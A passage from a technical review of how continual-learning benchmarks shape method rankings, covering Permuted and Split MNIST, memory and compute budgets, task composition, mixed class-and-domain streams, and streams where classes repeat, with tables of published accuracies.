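Permuted MNIST does not meet the first condition. Goodfellow and others introduced it in 2013 to study whether networks learn high-level concepts they can reuse when the pixels are rearranged. Researchers later adopted it as a general test of continual learning, and almost every published method did well on it. Farquhar and Gal object that a scrambled digit looks like nothing the network has seen before, while new situations in the real world often look confusingly similar to old ones.

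Their explanation concerns the first updates on a new task. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score of class k is

p(k) − y(k),

where p(k) is the probability that the network gives to class k, and y(k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a network that has learned the digits 0 to 4 sees its first 7 and is 99% sure that it is a 1. The gradient on the score for "1" is 0.99, so the update pushes hard against the weights that recognise 1s. If the network instead spreads its probability evenly over ten digits, as it might for a scrambled image, that gradient is only 0.1. The penalty in EWC or VCL does not grow with the size of the mistake. After a confident mistake, the loss on the new task overwhelms the penalty, and the network forgets before the penalty can have much effect.

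Farquhar and Gal checked this by training VCL on one task and then taking measurements during the first 15 small batches of a second task. The split version used the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the permuted version used ordinary digits and then scrambled ones. They measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when a network puts all its probability on one answer. Average entropy early in the second task was 0.003 in the split version and 0.453 in the permuted version. Over 100 runs, the new task's loss also produced much larger gradients in the final layer in the split version, both in absolute terms and relative to the gradients from the penalty.

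The explanation is probably incomplete. Predictions spread evenly over ten digits would have an entropy of about 2.3 (with natural logarithms), so the network was still far from undecided about scrambled images. If the only problem were that the penalty was too weak, strengthening it should help, but Farquhar and Gal multiplied it by 10, 100 and 1,000 on single-headed Split MNIST without a significant improvement. They infer that the penalty also pushes the weights in the wrong direction. This fits the argument that the old weights contain no information about how to separate old classes from new ones.

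The two benchmarks also differ in scenario, since single-headed Permuted MNIST is domain-incremental and the ten-way Split MNIST test is class-incremental. This difference cannot fully explain the results, because SI still did far better on Permuted MNIST than on Split MNIST when van de Ven and Tolias ran both as domain-incremental tests.

Permuting the pixels changes the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. A method that uses stored digits, but not the posterior that VCL carries over from earlier tasks, beats plain VCL on single-headed Split MNIST but ranks last when the pixels are permuted.

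### Revisiting old tasks and adding more of them

Farquhar and Gal broke the fourth condition by cycling through the five pairs of digits five times, with 10 passes over each task's data instead of 120. VCL without stored digits, which relies on regularisation alone, still did badly, and the versions with stored digits still did better. Because the order of methods stayed the same, they conclude that allowing revisits may not make a test misleading, even if it defeats the purpose of many applications. They ran only the three versions of VCL, so the result is weaker evidence about EWC. It is still what we would expect from the theory, since each visit trains the network on one pair at a time.

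The number of tasks matters more. VCL with stored examples looks about as good as VGR after two pairs of digits, and VGR pulls clearly ahead only later, so a two-task test would not have shown the difference. According to Farquhar and Gal, EWC in particular may deteriorate over a long stream because its importance estimates are accurate only near the weights at which it computed them, and many later tasks can move the network far from those weights.

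### Memory

The term "class-incremental" does not specify how many old examples a method may store. GDumb ("greedy sampler and dumb learner"), a deliberately simple method, showed how much can depend on this number. It fills a memory with examples from the stream while keeping the classes balanced. When the memory is full, it deletes examples from the largest class to make room for a new one. After each task, it trains a new network from scratch on the memory alone, as *FETCH* (2024) explains, so only the stored images carry over to the next task.

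Prabhu, Torr and Dokania (2020) argue in *GDumb* that many continual learning tests oversimplify the problem. They report that their method, also called GDumb, was the most accurate in almost all their experiments, often by a wide margin, even in settings that other methods were designed for. GDumb trains a network from scratch each time, so it has no old weights to protect. If it is still the most accurate, the test may mostly measure how well a network can learn from a small balanced sample.

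GDumb's lead depends on the size of that sample. *RanDumb* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) collects published scores for class-incremental CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes, where the learner sees each new image only once. It adds a baseline of the same name that stores no images and learns no features. The baseline passes the pixels through a fixed random transformation, corrects for correlations between the resulting numbers, and assigns each image to the class whose average is nearest.

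| Method | 100 stored images | 200 stored images | 1,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay (ER) | 19.4% | 29.7% | 43.8% |
| DER++ | 31.5% | 44.2% | 52.3% |
| GDumb | 23.3% | 35.9% | 61.2% |
| RanDumb (stores none) | 55.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% |

Memory size appears to change the ranking of methods, not only their scores. GDumb trails DER++ by eight points with 100 or 200 stored images but leads it by nine with 1,000. RanDumb beats all three replay methods except with the largest memory, where GDumb beats it.

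The last column of the table comes from a different published benchmark than the other two, so the evidence is less clean than the table suggests. Results on CIFAR-100 show how much this can matter. With ten tasks of ten classes, one pass through the data and 1,000 stored images, DER++ scores 21.4% in one of these benchmarks and 11.8% in the other. GDumb scores 18.1% in both, so the two methods swap ranks even though the stated conditions are the same. The difference must come from details such as the network or the training settings.

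Counting images is also unfair to methods that store something else. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) reimplemented 19 methods in one library and measured in megabytes everything each method stores beyond its main network, including images, features, prompts, extra modules and copies of old models. On CIFAR-10, iCaRL's accuracy rose from about 35% with 4 MB to 91.44% with 100 MB. WA, a replay method that rescales the output weights to reduce the bias towards new classes, reached 82.28% with nearly the same amount of memory. EWC and LwF were among the lowest in both memory use and accuracy.

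A budget of 100 MB hardly restricts a method on CIFAR-10, because it holds about 32,500 images at one byte per colour value, roughly two thirds of the training set. iCaRL's final score therefore comes close to measuring ordinary joint training.

Extra memory helped methods built on pretrained models much less. RanPAC puts a random projection and a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network, and its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet rose only from 88.33% to 89.55% when its extra memory grew from 16 MB to 439 MB. CODA-Prompt beat L2P, another prompt method, on all four datasets with less than 4% of L2P's memory. These memory figures exclude the main network, which is reasonable when comparing two methods that use the same network but favours pretrained methods over those trained from scratch. A standard vision transformer has about 86 million weights, which take up roughly 340 MB at 32-bit precision.

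### Passes over the data

Many class-incremental experiments train the network on each task's data dozens of times. Li and colleagues also tested their methods in a strict online setting, where the network goes through the data only once, in batches of ten images. The table compares final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in this setting with that in their reproductions of the original experiments, which used ten tasks of ten classes.

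| Method | Original settings | Single pass |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.95% | 5.27% |
| WA | 51.62% | 9.52% |
| L2P | 82.85% | 79.07% |
| DualPrompt | 83.22% | 76.22% |
| CODA-Prompt | 85.33% | 81.73% |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 78.91% | 79.42% |
| RanPAC | 91.83% | 88.14% |

The first two methods train a network from scratch, and the other five adapt a pretrained one. WA loses four fifths of its accuracy, while most of the pretrained methods lose between three and seven points. The top methods keep their order, but MoE-Adapter4CL, which adds small expert modules to CLIP, moves from last among the five to third. The original experiments also used their own memory sizes and learning rates, so the columns differ in more than the number of passes.

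Low accuracy after a single pass can reflect poor learning rather than forgetting. On CIFAR-10, EWC averaged exactly 10%, no better than guessing, though a network that remembered only the newest task should score higher. Even joint training does poorly with a single pass. In the RanDumb paper, a network that saw all of CIFAR-100 together, but only once, reached just 33.0%. RanDumb reached 28.6% with one class arriving at a time, while ER with 500 stored images reached 12.5%. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues conclude that under these restrictions the networks learn worse features than a random transformation provides. A single-pass test with little memory may therefore rank methods more by how quickly they learn than by how well they prevent forgetting.

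### Computing time

Farquhar and Gal measured computing time as well as accuracy. On single-headed Split MNIST, full VGR took about 52 minutes, including training its image generators, while VCL with stored digits took about seven. A reduced version of VGR took ten minutes and reached 90% accuracy instead of 96%. It was still more accurate than VCL, though also slower.

A fixed budget matters more when methods do extra work at every step. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argue that limits on memory are often the wrong restriction. Storing all of CLEAR, a large continual learning benchmark, in the cloud costs about six cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. They therefore let every method store all the old data but fixed the amount of training at each step of the stream. In their main experiments, a network could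 train on only about a quarter to a half of the stored data before the next step.

The baseline was plain replay, which trained on a class-balanced sample of all the images stored so far. Distillation methods must also run an older copy of the network on each image, so they received two thirds as many training iterations as the baseline. Methods that need a lot of computation to choose replay images received half as many. All methods started from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet.

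Neither group beat plain replay. On a class-incremental stream that added 1,000 new classes to the 1,000 in ImageNet, the best distillation method averaged 64.0% and plain replay averaged 64.9%. When the same images arrived in random order, the gap was one point. The gap was much wider on landmark photographs ordered by upload date, where distillation reached 26.4% and plain replay 35.7%.

To isolate the effect of the budget, one experiment on the landmarks data varied the number of training iterations per step. Plain replay finished 11.41 points ahead of the distillation method with 40 iterations and 3.85 points ahead with 400. The larger budget narrowed the gap without reversing the order, and a still larger one might let distillation catch up. However, this protocol differs from ordinary tests in two ways, because it restricts computing time more tightly and also removes the memory limit.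 An old copy of the network adds less when all the old images are available, so some of distillation's failure may be due to the unlimited memory.

How researchers account for computing time also affects other comparisons. According to Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, GDumb can do so well only because earlier tests set no firm limit on training at each step. The GDumb paper found that the relative performance of methods changes drastically with the number of steps in the stream. When Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues divided the landmarks into 20, 50 or 200 steps but kept total training the same, plain replay stayed ahead and the distillation methods kept their order. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier tests, where adding steps also changed the total amount of training.

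### Classes per task

Researchers can divide the same 100 classes into ten tasks of ten or fifty tasks of two, which leaves the final question of a class-incremental test unchanged. The RanDumb paper includes published single-pass results for both divisions of CIFAR-100, with 1,000 stored images throughout:

| Method | Ten classes per task | Two classes per task |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 15.7% | 8.3% |
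| MIR | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| DER++ | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| GDumb | 18.1% | 18.1% |

DER++ leads GDumb by three points with ten classes per task but trails it by nine with two. With ten classes per task, ER ties with MIR, which replays the stored images that the next update would harm most. With two, ER falls behind. GDumb's score stays the same because its memory contains the same balanced sample at the end of either stream. Smaller tasks also mean more tasks, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of task size from the effect of the number of times the data change. But the images, the memory and the scenario are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the change in ranking.

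The effect is far larger for methods that learn prompts for a pretrained model. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues gave these methods two classes in the first task and then one new class at a time. On CIFAR-100, L2P fell to 2.4%, DualPrompt to 2.3% and CODA-Prompt to 2.6%, whereas all three had scored above 80% with ten classes per task in the reproductions by Li and colleagues. RanPAC still reached 88.2% when classes arrived one at a time. Assigning each image to the nearest class average in the pretrained features, which needs no training beyond computing the averages, gave 78.3%.

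Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues suggest that a prompt learned on 20 or 50 classes, unlike one learned on two, picks out features that also help with later classes. *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free* (2024) supports part of this explanation. In its experiments, methods that select a prompt for each image learned prompts so similar that they behaved almost like a single shared prompt. The methods performed well because of this collapse, and making the prompts more task-specific tended to lower accuracy. If these methods rely mostly on one shared prompt, the quality of that prompt depends heavily on the variety of classes in early training.

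The training loss may be a simpler cause of part of the collapse. If a method's loss compares only the classes in the current task, a task with one class gives it nothing to compare, so the loss is zero whatever the network predicts. The prompt methods also kept the settings their designers had chosen for larger tasks, so retuning might recover some of the lost performance. The pretrained weights may also differ between the two studies. The collapse still matters to anyone choosing a method for a stream in which classes arrive one at a time, but it is unclear how much of it is due to prompting itself.

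### Which classes share a task

Experiments can also change which classes arrive together while keeping the number of classes fixed. Li and colleagues used five datasets of ten classes each: CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, house numbers (SVHN) and printed letters (notMNIST). In the first version, each dataset formed one task. In the second, they pooled all 50 classes and divided them into tasks at random, so one task might contain a handwritten 7, a dog and an aeroplane.

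| Method | One dataset per task | Classes mixed at random | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 26.24% | 28.70% | +2.46 |
| LwF | 39.79% | 54.86% | +15.07 |
| iCaRL | 81.18% | 81.79% | +0.61 |
| ER-ACE | 85.85% | 82.69% | −3.16 |
| DualPrompt | 73.53% | 52.81% | −20.72 |
| RanPAC | 87.10% | 58.02% | −29.08 |
| MoE-Adapter4CL | 52.94% | 76.78% | +23.84 |

RanPAC drops from second to eleventh among the 20 methods compared, and MoE-Adapter4CL climbs from seventeenth to sixth. Replay methods mostly keep their places, and ER-ACE, a variant of ER that limits how much new classes disturb old ones, moves into first. Results also vary more between runs in the mixed version, with standard deviations of 4.16 points for RanPAC and 6.17 for MoE-Adapter4CL, but the scores of these two methods change by several times those amounts. Li and colleagues interpret EWC's small gain as a benefit of its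 penalty in mixed tasks, but the gain is within EWC's run-to-run variation.

Li and colleagues argue that methods such as DualPrompt exploit what the classes in a task have in common, and that MoE-Adapter4CL benefits from mixed tasks because it can send different kinds of images to different experts. The decomposition into task identification and within-task prediction offers a further explanation for the prompt methods. When each task is a separate dataset, an image's style nearly identifies its task. After mixing, every task contains several styles, so choosing the right prompt becomes harder.

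Their explanation for RanPAC is less convincing. They blame its fixed random projection, but that projection has to separate the same 50 classes in both versions. RanPAC also fine-tunes the pretrained network on the first task, as Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues note. This is a more likely cause, because the mixing changes the first task.

The result is a reason for caution about streams made by joining whole datasets. It applies less to Split CIFAR-100, where researchers often already draw each task's classes at random, although all the classes contain the same kind of photograph.

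### The source of pretraining

Continual learning methods that use a pretrained model differ in which model they start from. In the reproductions by Li and colleagues, MoE-Adapter4CL and RAPF use CLIP, while the prompt methods and RanPAC use a vision transformer without CLIP's training on captions. In the single-pass tests, the two CLIP methods scored highest on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renderings of objects. MoE-Adapter4CL scored 86.59% and RAPF 79.52%, against 69.70% for RanPAC. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC scored higher than both CLIP methods, with 88.14% against 79.42% for MoE-Adapter4CL and 71.54% for RAPF. CLIP's training data probably explain some of these differences, but the methods also adapt their models differently, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

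Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. On the landmarks stream, they compared training the whole network with training only its output layer, which takes less compute per iteration and therefore received three times as many iterations. Starting from ImageNet features, training only the output layer finished 23.73 points behind. After additional pretraining on a billion Instagram images, it finished 9.45 points behind. The additional pretraining narrowed the gap without changing the order. But training only the output layer of the Instagram-pretrained model beat training all of the ImageNet model by 8.08 points on average. A comparison that gave each approach a different starting model could therefore have reached the opposite conclusion.

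### Rules for tuning

Most methods have settings, which researchers usually choose by running the whole stream of tasks many times and keeping the values that score best on held-out data from every task. A real continual learner could not do this, so van de Ven and Tolias recommend at least avoiding methods whose results depend heavily on their settings.

One alternative is to tune again for each task. *Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization for Continual Learning Scenarios* (Semola, Hurtado and colleagues, 2024) proposes searching all the settings during the first few tasks, estimating which of them affect accuracy most, and then adjusting only those. This saves computing time and lets the settings adapt to changes in the data. The learner still has to keep some old data, however, because the formula scores each choice on validation data from previous tasks as well as the current one.

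*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual procedure for choosing hyperparameters, which has access to the whole stream, with several realistic ones on popular benchmarks. None of the procedures was consistently better than the rest. Access to the whole stream may therefore give less of an advantage than critics fear, at least when researchers tune and test on the same stream.

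The advantage looks larger when the stream changes. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) chose the settings on one class-incremental stream and tested the methods on another. In more than 8,000 experiments, with and without pretrained models, most leading methods failed to reach their published accuracy. This is mainly evidence that the published scores are too high, but it would also affect rankings if some methods depend more on tuning than others. That is likely, because EWC is sensitive to its penalty strength.

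## Experiments with mixed changes and returning classes

In standard class-incremental tests, a class never reappears after its task ends, and in standard domain-incremental tests, no new classes appear. Few real data streams follow either rule. A self-driving car encounters new kinds of objects and new weather in no fixed order, and it encounters pedestrians almost every day.

### New classes and new domains in one stream

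In *Versatile Incremental Learning* (Park, Lee and Park, 2024), each new task can bring new classes, a new domain, or both, with no advance notice of which. The 2022 formalism of van de Ven and colleagues can represent this and other mixed scenarios.

The experiments used three datasets that label both the class and the domain of every image. iDigits has the ten digits in four domains. *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts* (2025) describes the other two, CORe50 and DomainNet. CORe50 shows 50 household objects in 11 recording sessions, eight indoors and three outdoors. DomainNet has 345 kinds of object in six styles, from photographs to quick doodles.

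Park and colleagues set up three tests on each dataset. On CORe50, the class-incremental test had five tasks of ten objects. The domain-incremental test had eight tasks, each with all 50 objects in a new session. The mixed test had 40 tasks, each with ten objects. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. LAE, like the prompt methods, adapts a pretrained network by training only a few extra weights. ICON is Park and colleagues' new method.

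| Method | Class-incremental | Domain-incremental | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 33.89 | 73.86 | 43.20 |
| LwF | 34.53 | 74.35 | 45.77 |
| L2P | 70.03 | 80.72 | 64.85 |
| DualPrompt | 71.96 | 81.41 | 66.21 |
| CODA-Prompt | 77.85 | 84.36 | 69.28 |
| S-Prompt | 68.27 | 86.50 | 52.88 |
| LAE | 77.11 | 83.09 | 77.11 |
| ICON | 80.85 | 89.01 | 83.18 |

Among the existing methods, S-Prompt scores highest in the domain-incremental test, which it was designed for. In the mixed test, it scores lowest of the five that adapt a pretrained network. On DomainNet, its mixed score (35.90%) is even below EWC's (36.68%). S-Prompt chooses one task's prompt and output head for each image, which works when every task is a different session. In the mixed stream, several tasks come from the same session and look alike, so S-Prompt can easily pick a head that doesn't cover the object in the image.

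*Domain Generalizable Continual Learning* (2025) also found that S-Prompt scored well below CODA-Prompt on a version of CORe50. In this version, each group of objects appears in only one session during training, and the test uses other sessions.

According to Park and colleagues, methods built for class-incremental learning have a different weakness. When a familiar class returns in a new domain, training overwrites the output weights learned for it in the old domain. ICON therefore gives a class an extra output unit if the network does much worse on it in the new domain. It also steers weight changes away from the directions that training took in dissimilar earlier tasks. On iDigits, these two additions raised mixed accuracy from 59.34% to 75.11%, and each contributed about half the gain.

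Later reruns of the mixed test make some of these numbers doubtful. *Universal Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2025) and *Online Versatile Incremental Learning* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) both report ICON scores three to seven points below the originals. All three of the 2024 paper's authors also co-wrote the second paper. The discrepancy is larger for the weak methods. Plain sequential training scored 14.04% on mixed CORe50 in the original paper and 69.6% in the rerun by Zhou and colleagues. In that rerun, EWC and CODA-Prompt, originally 26 points apart, scored 73.0% and 73.2%.

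One possible reason is the training loss, from which Zhou and colleagues exclude the outputs of all classes outside the current task when they train their own method. If they did the same for the other methods, plain training would no longer push down the scores of absent classes. The large gap between old and new methods in the 2024 table may therefore depend as much on this training detail as on the mixed stream.

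The rerun also included newer methods built for a single scenario. DUCT, a domain-incremental method, reached 80.1% on mixed CORe50, and CL-LoRA, a class-incremental one, reached 79.2%, compared with 80.6% for ICON. Neither collapsed as S-Prompt had. Zhou and colleagues then let the number of new classes and domains vary at random from task to task. All three lost about 23 points on CORe50, but their ranking stayed the same.

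### Natural changes of scene and time

Domain-incremental CORe50 is more natural than Permuted MNIST but tests forgetting less directly. *Robust Embodied Perception in Dynamic Environments via Disentangled Weight Fusion* (2026) describes the standard protocol, in which the model trains on eight sessions and is tested on images from the other three. *Stochastic Engrams for Efficient Continual Learning* (2025) points out that a score on this fixed test set combines retention with generalisation to new surroundings. A method can therefore do well by learning features that work in any setting, even if it loses some details of the earlier sessions. This may be why EWC looks so much better in the domain-incremental column above than in the class-incremental one.

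Other papers use CORe50 differently. *Residual SODAP* (2026) groups the objects into ten classes, trains on all 11 sessions in turn, and splits the images 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets. Its scores are not comparable with those from the standard protocol, even though both are domain-incremental tests on CORe50. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) tests one method in all three scenarios, but its task-incremental and domain-incremental tests use different datasets, so a change in ranking between them could come from the data rather than the scenario. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by using the same datasets in every scenario.

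CLEAR contains photographs taken between 2004 and 2014, so its domains are periods of time. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses the 100-class version and treats each of ten years as a task. Lee, Park and colleagues combined changing domains with new classes. In their stream, classes and domains come and go gradually, and the network sees the data only once. All methods started from a pretrained vision transformer. The table gives final accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. MVP is a prompt method for streams with blurred boundaries, and TopFlow is their proposed method.

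| Method | Stored images | CORe50 | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 0 | 16.07 | 19.93 |
| CODA-Prompt | 0 | 48.88 | 25.61 |
| ICON | 0 | 45.15 | 58.60 |
| DUCT | 0 | 47.24 | 65.46 |
| MVP | 0 | 52.84 | 77.11 |
| TopFlow | 0 | 66.20 | 80.64 |
| ER | 500 | 72.25 | 71.49 |

ICON leads CODA-Prompt by 33 points on CLEAR, but on CORe50 the difference between them is within run-to-run variation. On CORe50, ER with 500 stored images beats every method without a memory, but on CLEAR it loses to two of them. So the value of a small memory depends on the dataset even when the rules of the stream stay the same.

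Lee, Park and colleagues conclude that, when all methods may store images, simple methods such as ER tend to outperform the others, except TopFlow. Their results clearly support this only on iDigits. On CORe50 with 2,000 stored images, ER reached 76.61%, while MVP with a memory reached 82.39% and CBA, another replay method, reached 83.49%.

### The argument against never repeating a class

In a standard class-incremental test, each class belongs to exactly one task. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, call this the no-repetition constraint and write it as

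Cᵢ ∩ Cⱼ = ∅ for all i ≠ j,

where Cᵢ is the set of classes in task i. They object to it on two grounds. The first is realism, since a robot that handles objects or a car in traffic keeps meeting the same things. How often something returns also indicates how much it matters, and a stream without repetition removes that information. Cossu and colleagues suggest that it may be pointless to demand good predictions for a pattern that never occurs again. This is less convincing for rare but serious cases, such as an unusual disease.

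The second objection directly concerns rankings. Models easily forget a class that never returns, and replay is the most obvious remedy because it brings the class back. If the environment already repeats classes, replay adds less. Cossu and colleagues therefore suspect that replay is widely believed to be the best strategy partly because of how methods are tested. They ran no experiments of their own and rely mainly on a 2019 study by Stojanov and others, in which a model learned objects from changing viewpoints. Even a little repetition helped, and with more repetition the model's accuracy approached that of joint training.

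Cossu and colleagues also give a procedure for building a stream with repetition from any labelled dataset. The experimenter first decides which classes appear in which tasks. For each class, a program then divides the number of available images by the number of tasks in which the class appears, rounds down, and draws that many images for each of these tasks without reusing any. Here is an invented example with three classes of 12 images each:

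| | Cats | Dogs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Task 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Task 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Cats appear in three tasks and contribute four images to each, while dogs and birds appear in two and contribute six to each. Each image appears in only one task, so the network gets no more data than in an ordinary class-incremental test. Cats appear once with only dogs, once with only birds and once with both. In Farquhar and Gal's experiment, revisits brought back the same pairs of digits each time, so they never grouped a digit with a different one.

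### How much repetition changes the results

In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023), Hemati, Cossu and colleagues built two stream generators and tested existing methods on the resulting streams. The slot-based generator divides a dataset into N tasks with K slots each, and fills each slot with images of one class. Every image appears once. For MNIST with five tasks, K = 2 gives Split MNIST. With K = 4 there are 20 slots, so each digit appears in two tasks, with half of its images in each. With K = 10, every digit appears in every task.

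The experiments compared plain sequential training, EWC, LwF, A-GEM and ER on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet at increasing values of K. ER's advantage shrank as classes returned more often, but the other methods needed a great deal of repetition to catch up. LwF gained most, and on Tiny-ImageNet it overtook ER. EWC did best with a very weak penalty, so it added little beyond the effect of repetition.

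In the stream with the largest K, which Hemati, Cossu and colleagues call domain-incremental, every task contains a random sample of every class, so the data distribution doesn't change between tasks. Methods against forgetting predictably lose their advantage there, which is only weak evidence about domain-incremental streams in which the images do change. The streams with intermediate values of K are more informative.

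The second generator samples images and can reuse them, so a stream can be as long as the experimenter wants. It has four settings: the number of tasks, the number of images per task, a probability distribution for when each class first appears, and the probability that each class returns in any later task. In a stream of 500 tasks with a return probability of 0.2, ER was about 25 points more accurate than plain sequential training after 100 tasks but only 7 points more after 500. Early in plain sequential training, accuracy on a class fell to zero as soon as the class was absent from a task. Later it fell much less, even though this training method does nothing to prevent forgetting.

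This supports the claim that ordinary tests exaggerate forgetting. But average accuracy can hide what happens to classes that seldom return. In another experiment, 70% of the classes appeared in every task after their first appearance, and the other 30%, the rare classes, returned with a probability of 0.1. The table gives final accuracy in per cent for all classes and for those absent from the last task, all of which are rare.

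| Method | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, absent | Tiny-ImageNet, all | Tiny-ImageNet, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 49.0 | 7.3 | 29.1 | 2.0 |
| ER, random memory | 51.1 | 16.7 | 28.1 | 4.4 |
| ER, balanced memory | 55.3 | 34.5 | 28.8 | 10.0 |
| ER, frequency-aware memory | 57.8 | 44.7 | 30.4 | 15.3 |
| ER-ACE, frequency-aware memory | 58.8 | 65.3 | 22.2 | 28.0 |

A randomly filled replay memory has the same class imbalance as the stream, while a balanced one gives each class equal space. Hemati, Cossu and colleagues propose a frequency-aware memory that gives more space to classes that have appeared less often. On Tiny-ImageNet, plain sequential training beats ER-ACE by seven points over all classes but loses by 26 on the absent ones. Which method is better depends on whether rare classes matter. Replay remains valuable for these classes because the environment does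 not repeat them often enough.

### A competition on streams with repetition

*Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest direct comparison, a competition at the 2023 CVPR computer vision conference. Teams trained a network on streams that the sampling-based generator made from CIFAR-100. Each stream had 50 tasks of 2,000 images, and the final accuracy over all 100 classes decided the ranking.

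Teams could not store images, but they could store up to 200 other items, such as the network's internal features for an image. They had to build on Slim-ResNet-18, a small standard network, without pretraining. They could use as many copies of it as fitted into 4,000 MB of GPU memory during training, almost eight times what one copy needed. Training could take at most 500 minutes on one GPU, and computation at test time was unlimited.

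In the first phase, teams submitted predictions for three published streams. The organisers then asked the five best teams for their code and ran it on three new streams. One team withdrew after finding that its solution broke the rules. Another, linzz, finished second but did not describe its method. The other three all combined several networks trained on different parts of the stream.

HAT-CIR, the winner, trained two new copies of the network on each task, for a total of 100 copies. It scored each class with a weighted average of the outputs from the last three tasks that contained the class.

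Horde trains new feature networks only on selected tasks, freezes them, and feeds all their features into one shared output layer. To train this layer on absent classes, it converts the features of current images into stand-ins for the features of those classes. For example, a feature with the value 7 in a class with mean 4 and standard deviation 2 lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. For an absent class with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the stand-in is 11.5, which is also 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

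DWGRNet trains a separate branch on each task. At test time, it gives more weight to branches that are confident, have seen many classes and respond strongly to the image.

The organisers also ran standard methods on the same three streams. They then tested these methods and three of the finalists on ordinary class-incremental CIFAR-100, with 20 tasks of five classes each. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

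| Method | With repetition (mean of three streams) | Without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| HAT-CIR | 62.75 | 24.30 |
| linzz | 45.02 | – |
| Horde | 41.11 | 3.39 |
| DWGRNet | 40.91 | 7.59 |
| ER, 2,000 images | 21.91 | 25.35 |
| ER, 200 images | 9.87 | 3.74 |
| LwF | 9.83 | 1.82 |
| EWC | 7.14 | 1.71 |
| Sequential training | 7.83 | 1.67 |
| Joint training | 65.12 | 65.12 |

With repetition, every finalist scored far above ER with 2,000 stored images, and HAT-CIR came close to joint training. Without repetition, ER scored higher than all three finalists tested. Much of this difference may arise because separately trained networks don't compare classes from different tasks if classes never return. When classes return in new combinations, the networks together compare many more pairs. Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues likewise suggest that varied combinations lead to richer features, and they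 compare the effect to bagging, which trains several models on different samples of the data and combines their answers.

### How far the reversal can be trusted

Without repetition, ER leads HAT-CIR, the winner, by only about one point, and the paper reports no variation between runs, so the result is closer to a tie than to a defeat for HAT-CIR. The reversal is clear for Horde and DWGRNet. But this version of ER stored ten times as many items as the rules allowed, and they were real images. With 200 images, ER lost to HAT-CIR and DWGRNet on both kinds of stream and roughly tied with Horde on the stream without repetition.

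The two kinds of stream differ in size as well as repetition. One has 50 tasks and 100,000 images, counting repeats, while the other has 20 tasks and 50,000 images. Some of the finalists' losses could come from having less to train on.

The winner, HAT-CIR, also used a larger model than ER, which had a single network. Model size probably explains only part of HAT-CIR's lead over ER on streams with repetition, because an earlier version with one network averaged 38.9% on the three final streams, 17 points above ER. Using 100 copies of the network raised the average to 62.75%.

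Specialisation is harder to rule out, because the teams designed and tuned their methods on streams with repetition. Horde scored 3.39%, less than the 5% a network would score by classifying only the last five classes correctly. This suggests that Horde's design does not suit the new stream at all, and the result is weak evidence about ensembles in general.

*Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (Tscheschner, Veas and Masana, 2025) provides a better test. The three researchers, who were on the team behind Horde, compared a revised version of it with existing methods not designed for repetition. In both CIFAR-100 streams, the first task contains 50 classes. The stream without repetition then adds ten tasks of five new classes each, while the stream with repetition adds 99 small tasks, in which each of the 100 classes has a 15% chance of appearing. The table gives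 accuracy averaged over the whole stream and five runs, so the figures can't be compared with the competition's final scores.

| Method | Without repetition | With repetition | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | 14.2% | 36.2% | +22.0 |
| EWC | 45.9% | 47.7% | +1.8 |
| MAS | 45.9% | 49.3% | +3.4 |
| LwF | 47.9% | 45.7% | −2.2 |
| WA, 2,000 images | 42.7% | 50.4% | +7.7 |
| FeTrIL | 61.4% | 46.5% | −14.9 |
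| PRAKA | 63.1% | 43.1% | −20.0 |
| PASS | 62.1% | 30.2% | −31.9 |
| Horde, revised | 62.9% | 54.4% | −8.5 |

PASS leads EWC by 16 points when classes don't repeat but trails it by more than 17 when they do. Specialisation for unrepeated classes might explain this reversal, though specialisation for repeated ones cannot. PASS and PRAKA summarise each class's features when the class first appears, which works well if all of its images appear in that task. In the stream with repetition, a task contains only some of them. Tscheschner and colleagues suggest that the resulting poor summaries distort the features, and that distillation then preserves the distortion in later tasks. FeTrIL, which freezes its feature network after the first task, loses less.

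The revised Horde does well on both streams, so an ensemble designed for repetition can do well without it. The large first task and a bigger first network probably help, so the result does not show that the competition version would have recovered on the same stream.

The experiment counts against the more specific claim that the no-repetition rule favours replay. WA, the only replay method compared, is three points behind EWC without repetition and almost three points ahead with repetition. One replay method tested at one memory size is not enough to settle the question, and the larger number of small tasks may also have changed the ranking. Still, repetition can reduce forgetting without reducing the relative value of stored images.

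EWC and MAS did well when classes returned, but only if the training loss was restricted to the classes in the current task. When the loss covered all the outputs, accuracy collapsed with or without a penalty on the weights. This may also be why EWC scored only 7.14% in the competition, slightly less than plain sequential training. If so, its low rank reflects how the experimenters trained the output layer more than how EWC handles returning classes.

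## Tests on streams without given task boundaries

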